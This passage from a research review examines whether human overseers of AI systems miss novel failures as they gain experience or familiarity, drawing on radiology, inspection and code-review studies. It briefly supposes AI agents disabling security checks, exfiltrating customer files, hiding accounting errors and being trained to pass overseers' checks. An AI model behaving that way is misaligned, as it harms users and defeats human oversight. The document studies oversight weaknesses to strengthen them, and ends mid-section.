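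The short mate was also not a novel failure in the sense that matters for overseers. Every expert tested on the control position could find it there, so missing it was closer to a lapse. The chess results directly show that one familiar pattern can hide another that the person also knows. The eye-tracking results give some reason to think that experts would miss novel faults too, because a person who never looks at part of a transcript will miss whatever is there, but no experiment described here tested this.

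The evidence that skill protects experts is harder to apply to AI overseers. Grandmasters looked beyond the smothered mate at least partly because they knew the rarer pattern well, and no overseer knows a new kind of failure that well. The grandmasters' ability to recover from a poor first idea might still help overseers who have it, particularly if they can tell that a familiar explanation does not quite fit.

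Bilalić and colleagues chose chess positions that contained a strong distraction, and Wiley wrote puzzles to create one. Their results indicate how much a familiar answer can hurt when it is present. An overseer's losses also depend on how often a familiar fault appears beside an unfamiliar one in real oversight, which these experiments can't measure.

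## Experiments on specialists who are not told what else to look for

Unlike the chess players, an AI overseer who meets a new kind of failure has no hint that there is anything to find, and is usually looking for something else. Psychologists recreate that situation when they study inattentional blindness. They give people a demanding task, put something unexpected in plain view, and afterwards ask whether they saw it. In the best-known version, people count the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

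### Radiologists looking for lung nodules

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave 24 radiologists a task from their own field, searching five chest CT scans for lung nodules, which are small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. Each scan was a stack of cross-sectional images, and the radiologists had about three minutes to scroll through it. The last scan had 239 images, and the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into five of them. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed it.

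*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 papers by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), reports that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it, as shown by eye tracking. In the chess experiments, players who missed the short checkmate mostly looked at other squares. If reviewers of AI transcripts behave like the radiologists, a log showing that someone opened a file or scrolled past a line is poor evidence that they noticed what was there.

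Drew and colleagues gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, and all 25 missed the gorilla. The radiologists did only slightly better, with four noticing it. If training made no difference, all four people who noticed would still be radiologists about one time in twenty.

Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung scan, so they might do much better at spotting something that could kill the patient. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues tested this in *The invisible breast cancer* (2021) with 50 radiologists, half of them still in training. The radiologists had to mark every lung nodule at least 3 mm wide in a series of chest scans. The last scan came from a real patient and also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the width of the smallest nodules they had to mark. The mass was visible on 17 of the 66 slices.

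Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the last scan had seemed different, whether it showed anything else of medical relevance, and finally whether it showed signs of breast cancer or enlarged lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) missed the breast mass and 15 (30%) missed the lymph nodes. The true miss rates may be slightly higher, because a "yes" to the direct question counted as noticing, and two of the 17 radiologists credited with seeing the mass had also said they noticed no other medical finding. Williams and colleagues suggest that more radiologists noticed the lymph nodes because the nodes were inside the chest wall, where the radiologists were searching, while the mass was outside it.

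In a second study, 30 other radiologists looked at the same scan and a normal one, and marked what they found on a checklist that included lung nodules, a breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. Only one radiologist (3%) missed the mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. Nobody ticked either abnormality on the normal scan, so the radiologists were not ticking everything.

The second study changed several things at once. The radiologists worked online, read two scans instead of seven, and did not have to mark each nodule. Most importantly, the list named the breast mass. The result shows that radiologists could easily see the mass when they had it in mind, but not that a broader instruction would have worked as well without naming it. Every radiologist also knows what a breast tumour is, so missing one is a lapse. The gorilla is closer to a new kind of failure, although a real scan would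 never contain one.

### How much a Bayes factor of 3 establishes

The radiologists who saw the breast mass had 12.8 years of experience on average, and those who missed it had 12.1. Williams and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 3.35, which means the data were 3.35 times as probable if experience made no difference as if it did. For the lymph nodes, the Bayes factor was 3.14. Both figures are just above 3, the conventional threshold for moderate evidence.

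A Bayes factor is not itself the probability that a hypothesis is true. To get that, a reader has to supply the odds they would have given beforehand:

odds afterwards = Bayes factor × odds beforehand

Someone who started at even odds should now be 77% confident that experience makes no difference. Someone who started 80% confident that it does make a difference should now be only 54% confident.

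The Bayes factor also depends on how large a difference the rival hypothesis predicts, so data that are evidence against a large effect may be only weak evidence against a small one. The 95% confidence interval is more informative here. It runs from 8.3 years less experience among those who missed the mass to 7.0 years more, so a fairly substantial relationship in either direction is still possible. Multiplying the two Bayes factors would not give stronger evidence, because both come from the same 50 people reading the same scan.

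The study's evidence on recent practice, as distinct from seniority, is inconclusive. Radiologists who saw the mass read an average of 55 chest scans a week, compared with 33 for those who missed it, but the Bayes factor was 1.45, too close to 1 to favour either hypothesis. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than other radiologists.

### Experts compared with newcomers

All of Williams and colleagues' participants were trained, so their study shows little about how specialists compare with beginners. Memmert (2006) made that comparison with the original gorilla video in *The effects of eye movements, age, and expertise on inattentional blindness*. Of 24 basketball players with about 12 years' experience, 15 noticed the gorilla, compared with 8 of 24 students. In a separate experiment, children who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about a second, as long as children who noticed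 it.

The players' advantage came from years of playing the game in the video, but an AI overseer's experience may come from years of watching, and the evidence on watching is less encouraging. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tested soldiers who regularly monitored security cameras. The soldiers watched a video of a staged bicycle theft and drug deal, in which a woman in the background put down a suspicious parcel. Forty per cent of them noticed her, compared with 50% of people with no such experience, a difference that could be due to chance.

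Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined these results with others, covering 14 samples and 1,153 people. On average, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected thing. Experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28), so the data are compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage for experts to a large advantage. Results varied widely between studies. In one of the largest, 67% of experienced police officers noticed a pistol on the dashboard during a simulated traffic stop, compared with 42% of trainees.

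Ekelund and colleagues expected expertise to help most when the unexpected thing belonged to the expert's field, as the pistol did. They found no sign of this but had too few studies to rule it out. They suggest that expertise frees attention only if it makes the main task nearly automatic. Drew's radiologists were much better than untrained people at finding nodules but still found only 55% of them, so the search probably took all their attention. This weakens the case that practice helps overseers by freeing their attention, at least in jobs that stay hard for veterans.

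Experts sometimes did worse. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2017), in which anaesthetists and senior medical students watched a video of a simulated operation and reported anything abnormal. When the patient's head moved, 83% of the students noticed, but only 42% of the anaesthetists did. The students may have done better because they had not yet learned which events anaesthetists usually disregard.

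Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, tested that explanation more directly with 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices. Each person judged whether pairs of fingerprints matched, and one print in the sixth pair contained an image of a gorilla. Half of the participants saw a small gorilla near the edge of the print. The others saw one that covered most of the print and was made of slightly thickened ridges. Ridges thicken whenever a finger presses harder, so analysts learn to ignore such variation.

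Analysts and novices noticed the small gorilla about equally often, but only 2 of 20 analysts noticed the large one, compared with 9 of 20 novices. The analysts missed it more often even though they spent twice as long on the pair and were much better at matching prints. These counts include people who mentioned the gorilla only when questioned afterwards. When Robson and Tangen counted only those who mentioned it during the task, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The analysts were also about 20 years older on average, although age alone would not explain why they did worse only with the large gorilla.

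| Unexpected thing | Noticed by the more experienced | Noticed by the less experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in a ball game | 63% of 24 basketball players | 33% of 24 students |
| Pistol on a dashboard | 67% of 75 police officers | 42% of 100 trainees |
| Gorilla in a lung scan | 17% of 24 radiologists | 0% of 25 untrained people |
| Woman leaving a parcel | 40% of 43 camera operators | 50% of 44 others |
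| Patient's head moving | 42% of 31 anaesthetists | 83% of 46 medical students |
| Small gorilla in a fingerprint | 30% of 20 analysts | 20% of 20 novices |
| Large gorilla in a fingerprint | 10% of 20 analysts | 45% of 20 novices |

The fingerprint experiment is the clearest case so far of experts overlooking something in their own field that novices saw. It also suggests how experience might put an AI overseer at a disadvantage. A developer who has worked with a coding agent for a year knows that its code comments are wordy and harmless, and skips them. If the agent then writes in a comment that it has turned off a security check to make the program run, a newcomer who still reads the comments is more likely to notice.

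The largest study of experience in this area is De Cassai, Negro and colleagues' *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* (2021), an online survey that put a gorilla's head in the chest X-ray of a fictional patient. Of 699 respondents, 34 reported it: 7% of trainees, 5% of specialists with up to ten years' experience and 3% of those with more. The decline is suggestive, but the percentages are rough because only eight people in the most senior group reported the gorilla. Respondents also had to mention it when asked for comments, so senior doctors may have seen it as often as trainees but been less inclined to mention it.

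### What a narrow task does

Seniority therefore has no consistent effect. Narrowing the task has a more predictable one, shown most clearly in an experiment by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues that Hults and colleagues review. Surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation with a swab left at the edge of the picture. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. The researchers assigned people to the two tasks and told neither group about the swab, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of Williams and colleagues' second study. About 90% of people in both groups noticed a stitch in the centre of the picture, which suggests that the narrow task mainly made people miss things away from the action.

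Hults and colleagues also cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with a known type of lesion. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesion in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion missed it in an average of four or five.

One experiment in the review seems to show the opposite. Radiologists read abdominal scans after learning that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched that organ more thoroughly but found about as many abnormalities in the other one. However, their task was to report anything that concerned them. Being told where to concentrate evidently causes fewer misses than being given a task that excludes everything else.

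Across these experiments, narrowing the task either lowered the chance of noticing something unexpected or left it unchanged, while greater seniority raised it in some studies and lowered it in others. An overseer's instructions are therefore the first thing to consider when predicting whether they will miss a new kind of failure, ahead of their time in the job. Hiring for talent may not help much. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles in which standard tests of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice unexpected objects.

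### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of the things they are actively looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It matters in breast cancer screening, where only three or four in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how the rarity of cancer affected 14 radiologists with 5 to 30 years' experience. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and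 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

Evans and colleagues also report false alarms, so we can calculate sensitivity (d') and criterion (c), which distinguish being less able to notice something from being less willing to report it.

| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
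| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 0.88 | 0.27 | 1.79 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists wanted more evidence before calling a case suspicious than they did in the laboratory. They also seem to have been somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but with only 50 cancers, the drop in d' could easily be chance. The shift in criterion is less likely to be chance, and it agrees with earlier laboratory work. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, yet they missed fewer cancers.

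*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports a similar pattern in baggage screening. When only 2% of bags contain a threat, people are less likely to spot a threat or raise a false alarm than when 50% do. They also clear safe bags faster and look at fewer of the objects in each bag. So rarity probably makes people search less, as well as making them more reluctant to report a threat.

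Training does not remove the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners checked five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected them better in the fourth set, and remained better in the fifth, when weapons were rare again. Recent experience of how often faults occur therefore seems to affect how people search. New overseers who come straight from a training course full of faults could have a temporary advantage over senior colleagues who have spent months approving sound work.

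Data from a smartphone game called Airport Scanner suggest that the prevalence effect can persist even when people find targets often. Half of the bags in the game contained something forbidden, yet players found 30 very rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags (Medical Xpress, 2013). The players were amateurs, and they had less practice at recognising the rare items. Still, the result implies that an annotator who flags dozens of ordinary errors a day could overlook an unusual one.

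Practice on known targets seems to help little when a target is new and not just rare. *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, from innovations report, describes an experiment where 16 young adults practised finding knives in X-rayed bags. They improved, but the improvement did not carry over when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives. This does not mean that practice made anyone worse at finding unfamiliar knives.

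### How far pictures resemble transcripts and code

Reading a CT scan is much like reviewing a long transcript of an AI agent's work. In both, the reader searches a large amount of mostly harmless material for a few kinds of fault and decides when to stop. The reviewer's task can also be as narrow as the radiologist's. A reviewer told to check whether a model lied to a customer is in much the same position as a radiologist counting nodules, and might miss a line in which the model copies the customer's file to an outside server. Developers can also narrow the task themselves, without any instructions, if they only want to know whether a new web page loads.

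The comparison is weaker for how people take in the material. A gorilla or a 9 cm mass is visible at a glance, and anyone can point to it afterwards. Readers have to go through text line by line, and many skip parts of it. Overseers are therefore probably more likely than people viewing images to miss a fault because they never read it, and less likely to miss one they looked at. Researchers have begun to study inattentional blindness in text as well, and *Don't blink* concerns physicians who read written radiology reports.

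Understanding also matters more in code. Untrained people can recognise a gorilla in a fingerprint, but they cannot tell that a program deletes its backups before checking whether the new copy is complete. Novices' wider attention doesn't help them find such faults if they lack the knowledge to interpret what they see, so the gorilla experiments probably understate the value of experience. The experiments are a better guide to faults that any attentive reader would understand, such as an agent's plain statement, halfway through a long log, that it has ignored an instruction.

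## Field records of inspectors, auditors and journal reviewers

A laboratory session ends within an hour or two, but an overseer's habits form over months and years. The records of restaurant inspectors, factory auditors and journal reviewers cover such periods. Like AI overseers, they examine others' work and decide whether to object. But researchers did not plant the faults, so they cannot count the ones that every inspector missed.

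In return, some of these records distinguish experience in a job from familiarity with one site, which the laboratory experiments did not.

### Factory auditors who return

Companies that buy from factories abroad often pay auditors to check working conditions there, but these checks can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. To find out what affects the number of problems auditors report, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries.

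Audit teams reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. In 15% of audits, at least one team member had audited the same factory before. These teams reported about 4% fewer violations than other teams would have, or 6.2 on average. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03).

Experience in the job had the opposite effect. Let T be the number of years that the longest-serving member of a team had worked for the auditing company. With everything else equal, the estimate is

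log(expected violations) = 0.07T − 0.004T² + a constant

As T goes from one year to five, the right-hand side rises by 0.18, which means about 20% more violations. From five years to nine it rises by only 0.06, which means 6% more violations, and then it levels off. The curve is unreliable for very long careers because the coefficients are rounded and few teams had anyone with more than nine years' service.

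Teams also reported more violations when their best-trained member had taken more in-house courses, about one more for every seven courses (0.14 per course). These courses taught specific skills, such as how to detect a falsified payroll. Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not report significantly more violations.

Auditors therefore report more violations as they gain expertise and fewer when they are familiar with a factory, but expertise has the larger effect here. On these estimates, an auditor with five years' service who returns to a factory still reports about 15% more violations than a first-year auditor who has never seen it. A company that replaced its veterans with beginners to avoid familiarity would therefore have fewer violations reported. It could avoid familiarity without losing expertise by sending a different veteran.

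A drop in violations could also mean that managers had fixed problems. To account for this, Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. The adjustment matters because a factory's second audit found nearly one fewer violation than its first, whoever carried it out. The auditing company also chose auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team, so it had no obvious tendency to send familiar auditors to cleaner factories. This is reassuring, although the assignments were not random.

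The harder problem is that a violation count depends on both what auditors notice and what they are willing to report. Returning auditors may look mainly where they found problems last time, or they may have grown friendly with the managers. Short and colleagues expected both effects but could not separate them. Their data do show that willingness matters. Audits paid for by the factory or its agents recorded 8% fewer violations than audits paid for by the buyer, an effect twice as large as that of familiarity. Who pays can't change an auditor's skill, but it can change how hard the auditor looks and what goes into the report.

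### What changes after a restaurant inspector's first visit

Florida's restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced and work through a form with 55 items, from food temperature to fire extinguishers. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 of their inspections between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 that returning inspectors reported.

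Recorded violations at a restaurant jump when a new inspector arrives, fall sharply on that inspector's second visit and then hardly change until the next new inspector. In one of Jin and Lee's worked cases, critical violations (the most serious category in their summary of the form) fall by 0.29 between an inspector's first and second visits but by only 0.013 between the second and third.

This change between the first visit and the second does not look like habituation, which should build up gradually, because one visit was enough to cause it. The visits were also about six months apart, long enough for a dulled response to recover. Tiredness within a single day fits habituation better, since inspectors reported about 4% fewer violations for each inspection they had already done that day.

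Jin and Lee propose two such causes. First, a restaurant may learn what its inspector cares about. If the inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature, the manager cleans the bathrooms, and a new inspector who measures food temperature then finds many violations. Second, the inspector may become less attentive. On a first visit, the inspector doesn't know where the problems are and checks everywhere, but on the second it seems efficient to return to the places that were bad last time.

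To separate these, Jin and Lee estimated each inspector's usual strictness, s, from that inspector's whole record across restaurants. Leaving out their other adjustments, such as the restaurant's age and the introduction of handheld computers, the model is

log(expected violations) = a × New + s(current) + b × [s(current) − s(previous)]

New is 1 on an inspector's first visit and 0 afterwards. If restaurants tailor their efforts to the previous inspector, b should be positive, because a stricter successor will catch them unprepared. If inspectors look harder the first time, a should be positive regardless of who inspected before.

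For critical violations, b was 0.038, so an inspector 65% stricter than the last one (a difference of 0.5 in s) would find only 1.9% more violations because the restaurant had prepared for someone else. For the other two categories, b was close to zero or slightly negative. The first-visit effect still accounted for most of the gap between new and returning inspectors. Compared with the previous inspector making a second visit, a new inspector reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more "risk factors" such as cross-contamination, and 12.7% more minor violations.

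Jin and Lee attribute this remainder to attention, but nobody watched the inspectors at work. The remainder would also include any ways managers adapted to an inspector's habits that the three broad categories were too coarse to show, such as learning that the inspector always checks one particular fridge. Jin and Lee partly tested for this by analysing four common items separately, and new inspectors still reported 4% to 17% more violations.

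Another possibility is regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they are supposed to police. Jin and Lee reject it because owners would gain little from bribery. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, a separate office set the amount, and restaurants could appeal. An owner determined to bribe an inspector would also do so on the first visit rather than the second. This is a good argument against bribery but a weaker one against friendliness, which involves no payment and takes time to develop. However, if inspectors were only overlooking small problems for managers they liked, the gap should have been widest for minor violations, but it was widest for critical ones.

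The first-visit effect could also arise if the state sent new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. Jin and Lee found that a restaurant with more violations at its last inspection was, if anything, very slightly less likely to get a new inspector, although a higher number of critical violations made one slightly more likely. They then used only the inspector changes predictable from retirements and hiring in the surrounding area, which have nothing to do with the hygiene of any one kitchen. The first-visit effect for critical violations was almost the same, at 0.27 extra per inspection. Matching inspections that had a similar chance of getting a new inspector gave similar results.

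### When experience makes inspectors report less

Florida's results for general experience conflict with those from the factory audits. Inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than others, even after Jin and Lee adjusted for first visits. Jin and Lee suggest that novices remember their training best and are still learning where to look. Short and colleagues also cite studies in which experienced government inspectors were less strict than new ones.

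One explanation is that novices object more without noticing more. Short and colleagues draw on Bardach and Kagan's older account of government inspection, in which new inspectors write down every violation they see because they know too little about the industry to judge which ones are dangerous. Veterans see the same minor violations but don't record them, which in signal-detection terms means their criterion for reporting has risen.

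The two jobs may also reward different skills. A restaurant inspector needs diligence more than cunning, because a dirty counter is in plain view. Factory managers hide their worst violations, so experienced auditors learn tricks such as how to tell that a factory employs children who are absent on the day of the audit. If this is right, experience should help an AI overseer more when the evidence is hard to find, as when a model has covered up a mistake in a company's accounts, than when a developer only has to read a plainly worded request and take it seriously.

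### Medical-device recalls as a yardstick

Reported violations can fall because a site improved or because its inspector got worse. Researchers can tell these apart if they have later evidence of quality that the inspector did not produce. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, used medical device recalls as this evidence. They linked 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. Ball explains in Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017) that recalls are a more objective measure than violations because they are hard to manipulate. A friendly investigator can leave a problem out of a report, but the faulty device will still reach patients.

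On an investigator's first visit to a plant, a good inspection result was associated with a 31% lower risk of a recall than a bad one. On later visits by the same investigator, the result no longer predicted recalls. Whatever the result, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The figure for third visits is less certain because the data contain only 171 of them, compared with 1,285 second visits.

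In most versions of Ball and colleagues' analysis, experience at *other* plants had no relation to recalls. When they compared each investigator with himself or herself over time, more inspections at other plants went with slightly fewer recalls.

| Setting | Returning to the same site | More experience in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Factory audits | 4% fewer violations reported | More violations reported, levelling off after several years |
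| Restaurant inspections | 11–15% fewer violations reported | Fewer violations reported than by novices |
| Medical-device plants | Recall risk 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third | Little or no relation to recalls |

In all three settings, people did worse at sites they knew well. General experience helped in one setting, lowered the number of problems they found in another and hardly mattered in the third. A manager of AI overseers therefore has more reason to worry about an overseer's year with one model than about ten years in the field.

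In the recall study, returning investigators gave plants the worst of the FDA's three grades about as often as newcomers did. If familiarity had only made them more lenient, they should have given fewer bad grades. They seem to have objected as often as before but less accurately, which suggests lower sensitivity. The estimate is imprecise, however, and each extra visit might have raised or lowered the odds of a bad grade by roughly a fifth.

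A wrong prediction also doesn't prove that the investigator missed anything. Inspections are normally about two years apart, so a plant could deserve its good grade on the day and then deteriorate. Siemsen suggests that familiarity may let plant managers relax their standards, in which case part of the fault lies with the plant rather than with the investigator's ability to spot problems.

In 73% of repeat visits, the same investigator had also made the previous visit, while in the other 27% a colleague had inspected the plant in between. Ball and colleagues found that the risk of a recall rose by about 22% with each back-to-back visit but was about 40% lower with each return after a colleague's visit. So knowing a plant does not seem to make an investigator permanently less observant. The problem is an unbroken run of visits, during which managers know whom to expect and nobody else looks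 at what the investigator has stopped checking. But the 40% drop is surprisingly large, rests on only 423 visits, and may partly reflect which plants had such visits.

Training can adapt an AI model to its overseers, with an effect similar to a plant manager's familiarity with an investigator. If a developer trains a model on the same annotators' ratings month after month, the training rewards whatever satisfies those annotators, including answers with faults they never check for. If they then report fewer faults, the model may have become better at passing their checks without improving much otherwise. The equivalent of a recall would be an event after approval, such as a data leak or an emergency withdrawal of the model, that happens whether or not the overseer was satisfied.

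### Journal reviewers over fourteen years

Journal reviewers judge a new manuscript each time, so they have no single site to become familiar with. Any decline in their performance must come from the job itself or from their lives outside it. Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch looked for such a decline at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors rate every review from 1 to 5. *The Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers* (2010) covers 14,808 reviews by 1,499 reviewers, which 84 editors rated over 14 years. Scores declined for 92% of the reviewers.

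The decline was slow, averaging 0.04 points a year according to Davis in *That Certain Age*. Earlier work had suggested that editors notice a difference of about half a point, which an average reviewer would take 12.5 years to lose. According to Retraction Watch, only 3% of the declining reviewers would lose that much in under five years. Better reviewers declined at about half the rate of worse ones, and length of service made no difference to the rate. The reviewers wrote only about ten reviews each on average, so the small average decline is more reliable than any one person's trend or the exact figure of 92%.

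The pool's average score did not fall, because new recruits scored higher than the reviewers they replaced. An editor who watched only that average would have concluded that experience did no harm. A manager of annotators could make the same mistake if turnover is high.

Callaham and McCulloch suggest that reviewers may think more slowly as they age, have outdated knowledge, make up their minds too early, stop following the journal's instructions, or have less time and interest. Ageing seems the weakest explanation, since nobody in the study had more than 14 years between their first and last reviews, and many people start reviewing when they are young. Callaham favoured motivation. In a comment at Retraction Watch, he wrote that he still reviewed occasionally but was no longer willing to set out his concerns in as much detail.

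Callaham added that many manuscripts now "fall into predictable and easily recognizable categories". This is close to what Dane means by entrenchment, although he offers it as a reason for boredom. A reviewer who sorts each paper into a known type could save time on most of them but misjudge one that fits no type. The scores can't show whether this happened.

The ratings can't show much about detection either. Readers who commented on Davis's article pointed out that the ratings measure usefulness to editors and authors, so a senior scientist who correctly dismisses a hopeless paper in two lines gets a poor score. Others suggested that reviewers become kinder over time. An editor's rating depends on how much the reviewer noticed, how much of that they wrote down, and how politely they wrote it. All three could change over a career without any loss of skill.

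Lack of feedback may also matter, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. Reviewers at most journals hear little about the quality of their reviews. But reviewers at the *Annals* see the other reviews of the same manuscript and the editor's decision, and most still got worse. Seeing colleagues' reviews is evidently not enough to maintain quality, at least in unpaid work done alongside a busy career.

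Studies of doctors have found similar results. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge and quality of care relate to their years in practice. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Only two found any improvement without a later decline. Much of this may be due to when the doctors trained. A doctor who learned a treatment in 1975 may still use it after newer graduates have learned a better one. If so, the remedy is to update doctors' knowledge, and AI overseers may need such updates far more often, because models change faster than medicine.

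### Endoscopists after AI arrived

People can also lose skill because a machine has taken over part of their work, as Bainbridge described and as Mitchell and colleagues fear in AI overseers. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. Nineteen endoscopists, with an average of 27.6 years' experience and more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, began to use an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system switched on automatically for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

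Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex.

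The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate in both periods, about six per 100 examinations, so whatever they were missing was probably less advanced. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the comparison covers only three months on either side in one country, and that the season or the mix of patients could have contributed. The earlier period was mostly autumn and the later one mostly winter.

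A larger trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before AI and in 27.2% after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after its removal.

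The two results conflict less than they appear to. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth were 0.69 times as high after AI arrived (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), adjusted for differences between patients. Among Norway's experienced doctors, the odds were 0.93 times as high after AI was removed (0.76 to 1.12), without that adjustment. The ranges overlap, so a modest loss in both countries is possible. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which are easy to miss. Still, the Norwegian comparison is the more direct test, because the doctors used AI for several months and then lost it completely, so lasting harm from a few months' use now looks doubtful.

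This kind of decline matters for overseers who rely on AI monitors, such as a safety reviewer whose software highlights suspicious lines in a transcript. The reviewer might search the unhighlighted lines less carefully, and a monitor is most likely to miss a fault when it is new. But the reviewer's experience would not be the cause, because a newcomer with the same software would have the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, having never learned to search without it.

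### Faults that the forms left out

None of these records separates new kinds of fault from familiar ones. Short and colleagues counted only standard violations, such as blocked exits or missing first-aid supplies, each marked yes or no. If an auditor noticed a danger that was not on the list, it did not add to the count. The study's finding that experience helps therefore covers only known faults, and an auditor could get better at spotting these while getting worse at spotting others.

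Florida's form includes one item for other unsafe or unsanitary conditions. Comparing new and returning inspectors on that item alone would address the question slightly better, although most of what inspectors enter there is probably familiar too. Editors gave each journal review a single overall score. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas and cancers but excluded another type of growth, sessile serrated lesions, to keep their measure consistent with earlier research.

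Recalls, by contrast, do not depend on a list, so a company may have to recall a device for a defect that no investigator had thought to look for. Ball and colleagues grouped all kinds of defect together, but researchers could use the recall notices to separate the defects that earlier inspections had covered from the new ones, and test whether familiarity does more harm with the new ones.

There is some reason to expect that experience makes inspectors worse at spotting new kinds of fault. If returning inspectors concentrate on the places where they found trouble before, as Jin and Lee suppose, they will still catch familiar faults that recur in their usual places, but new kinds of fault are more likely to be somewhere they no longer look.

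## Records of people reviewing the work of AI agents

Software developers have produced the largest record of people checking what AI models do, because their tools log approvals and refusals. Like the inspection records, these logs show how decisions change over months, but not whether any particular approval was a mistake. Several research groups have now run experiments with faults they planted themselves, although *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) still describes formal research on how developers oversee agents as lacking.

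### Pull requests and permission prompts

A pull request is a proposal to change a shared program. For example, if an online shop charges the wrong postage to Ireland, someone can copy the code, correct the mistake and submit the correction as a pull request on a website such as GitHub, which displays the lines removed and added. A reviewer reads the change and may comment on particular lines (inline comments). The reviewer then approves the change, requests changes, or leaves comments without a verdict. Once the people who run the project are satisfied, they merge the change into the program. An AI coding agent can now copy the code, change it and submit the pull request.

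A permission prompt comes earlier, while the agent is still working. Before running a command, such as one that deletes a folder of temporary files, the agent shows it to the user and waits for them to allow or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for permission by default before running any command or changing any file.

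The reviewer of a pull request reads finished work and can return to it later, whereas a user facing an approval prompt has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of another task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in its code. If the agent opens a file of passwords while correcting the postage, the pull request will look the same as if it hadn't.

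### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether reviewers grow more lenient. It uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects, and covers the first seven months of 2025. Four hundred people had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The study compares each person's early reviews with their later ones.

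Approvals rose from 30.1% of early reviews to 36.8% of late ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also divided the reviews into tenths by each reviewer's progress.

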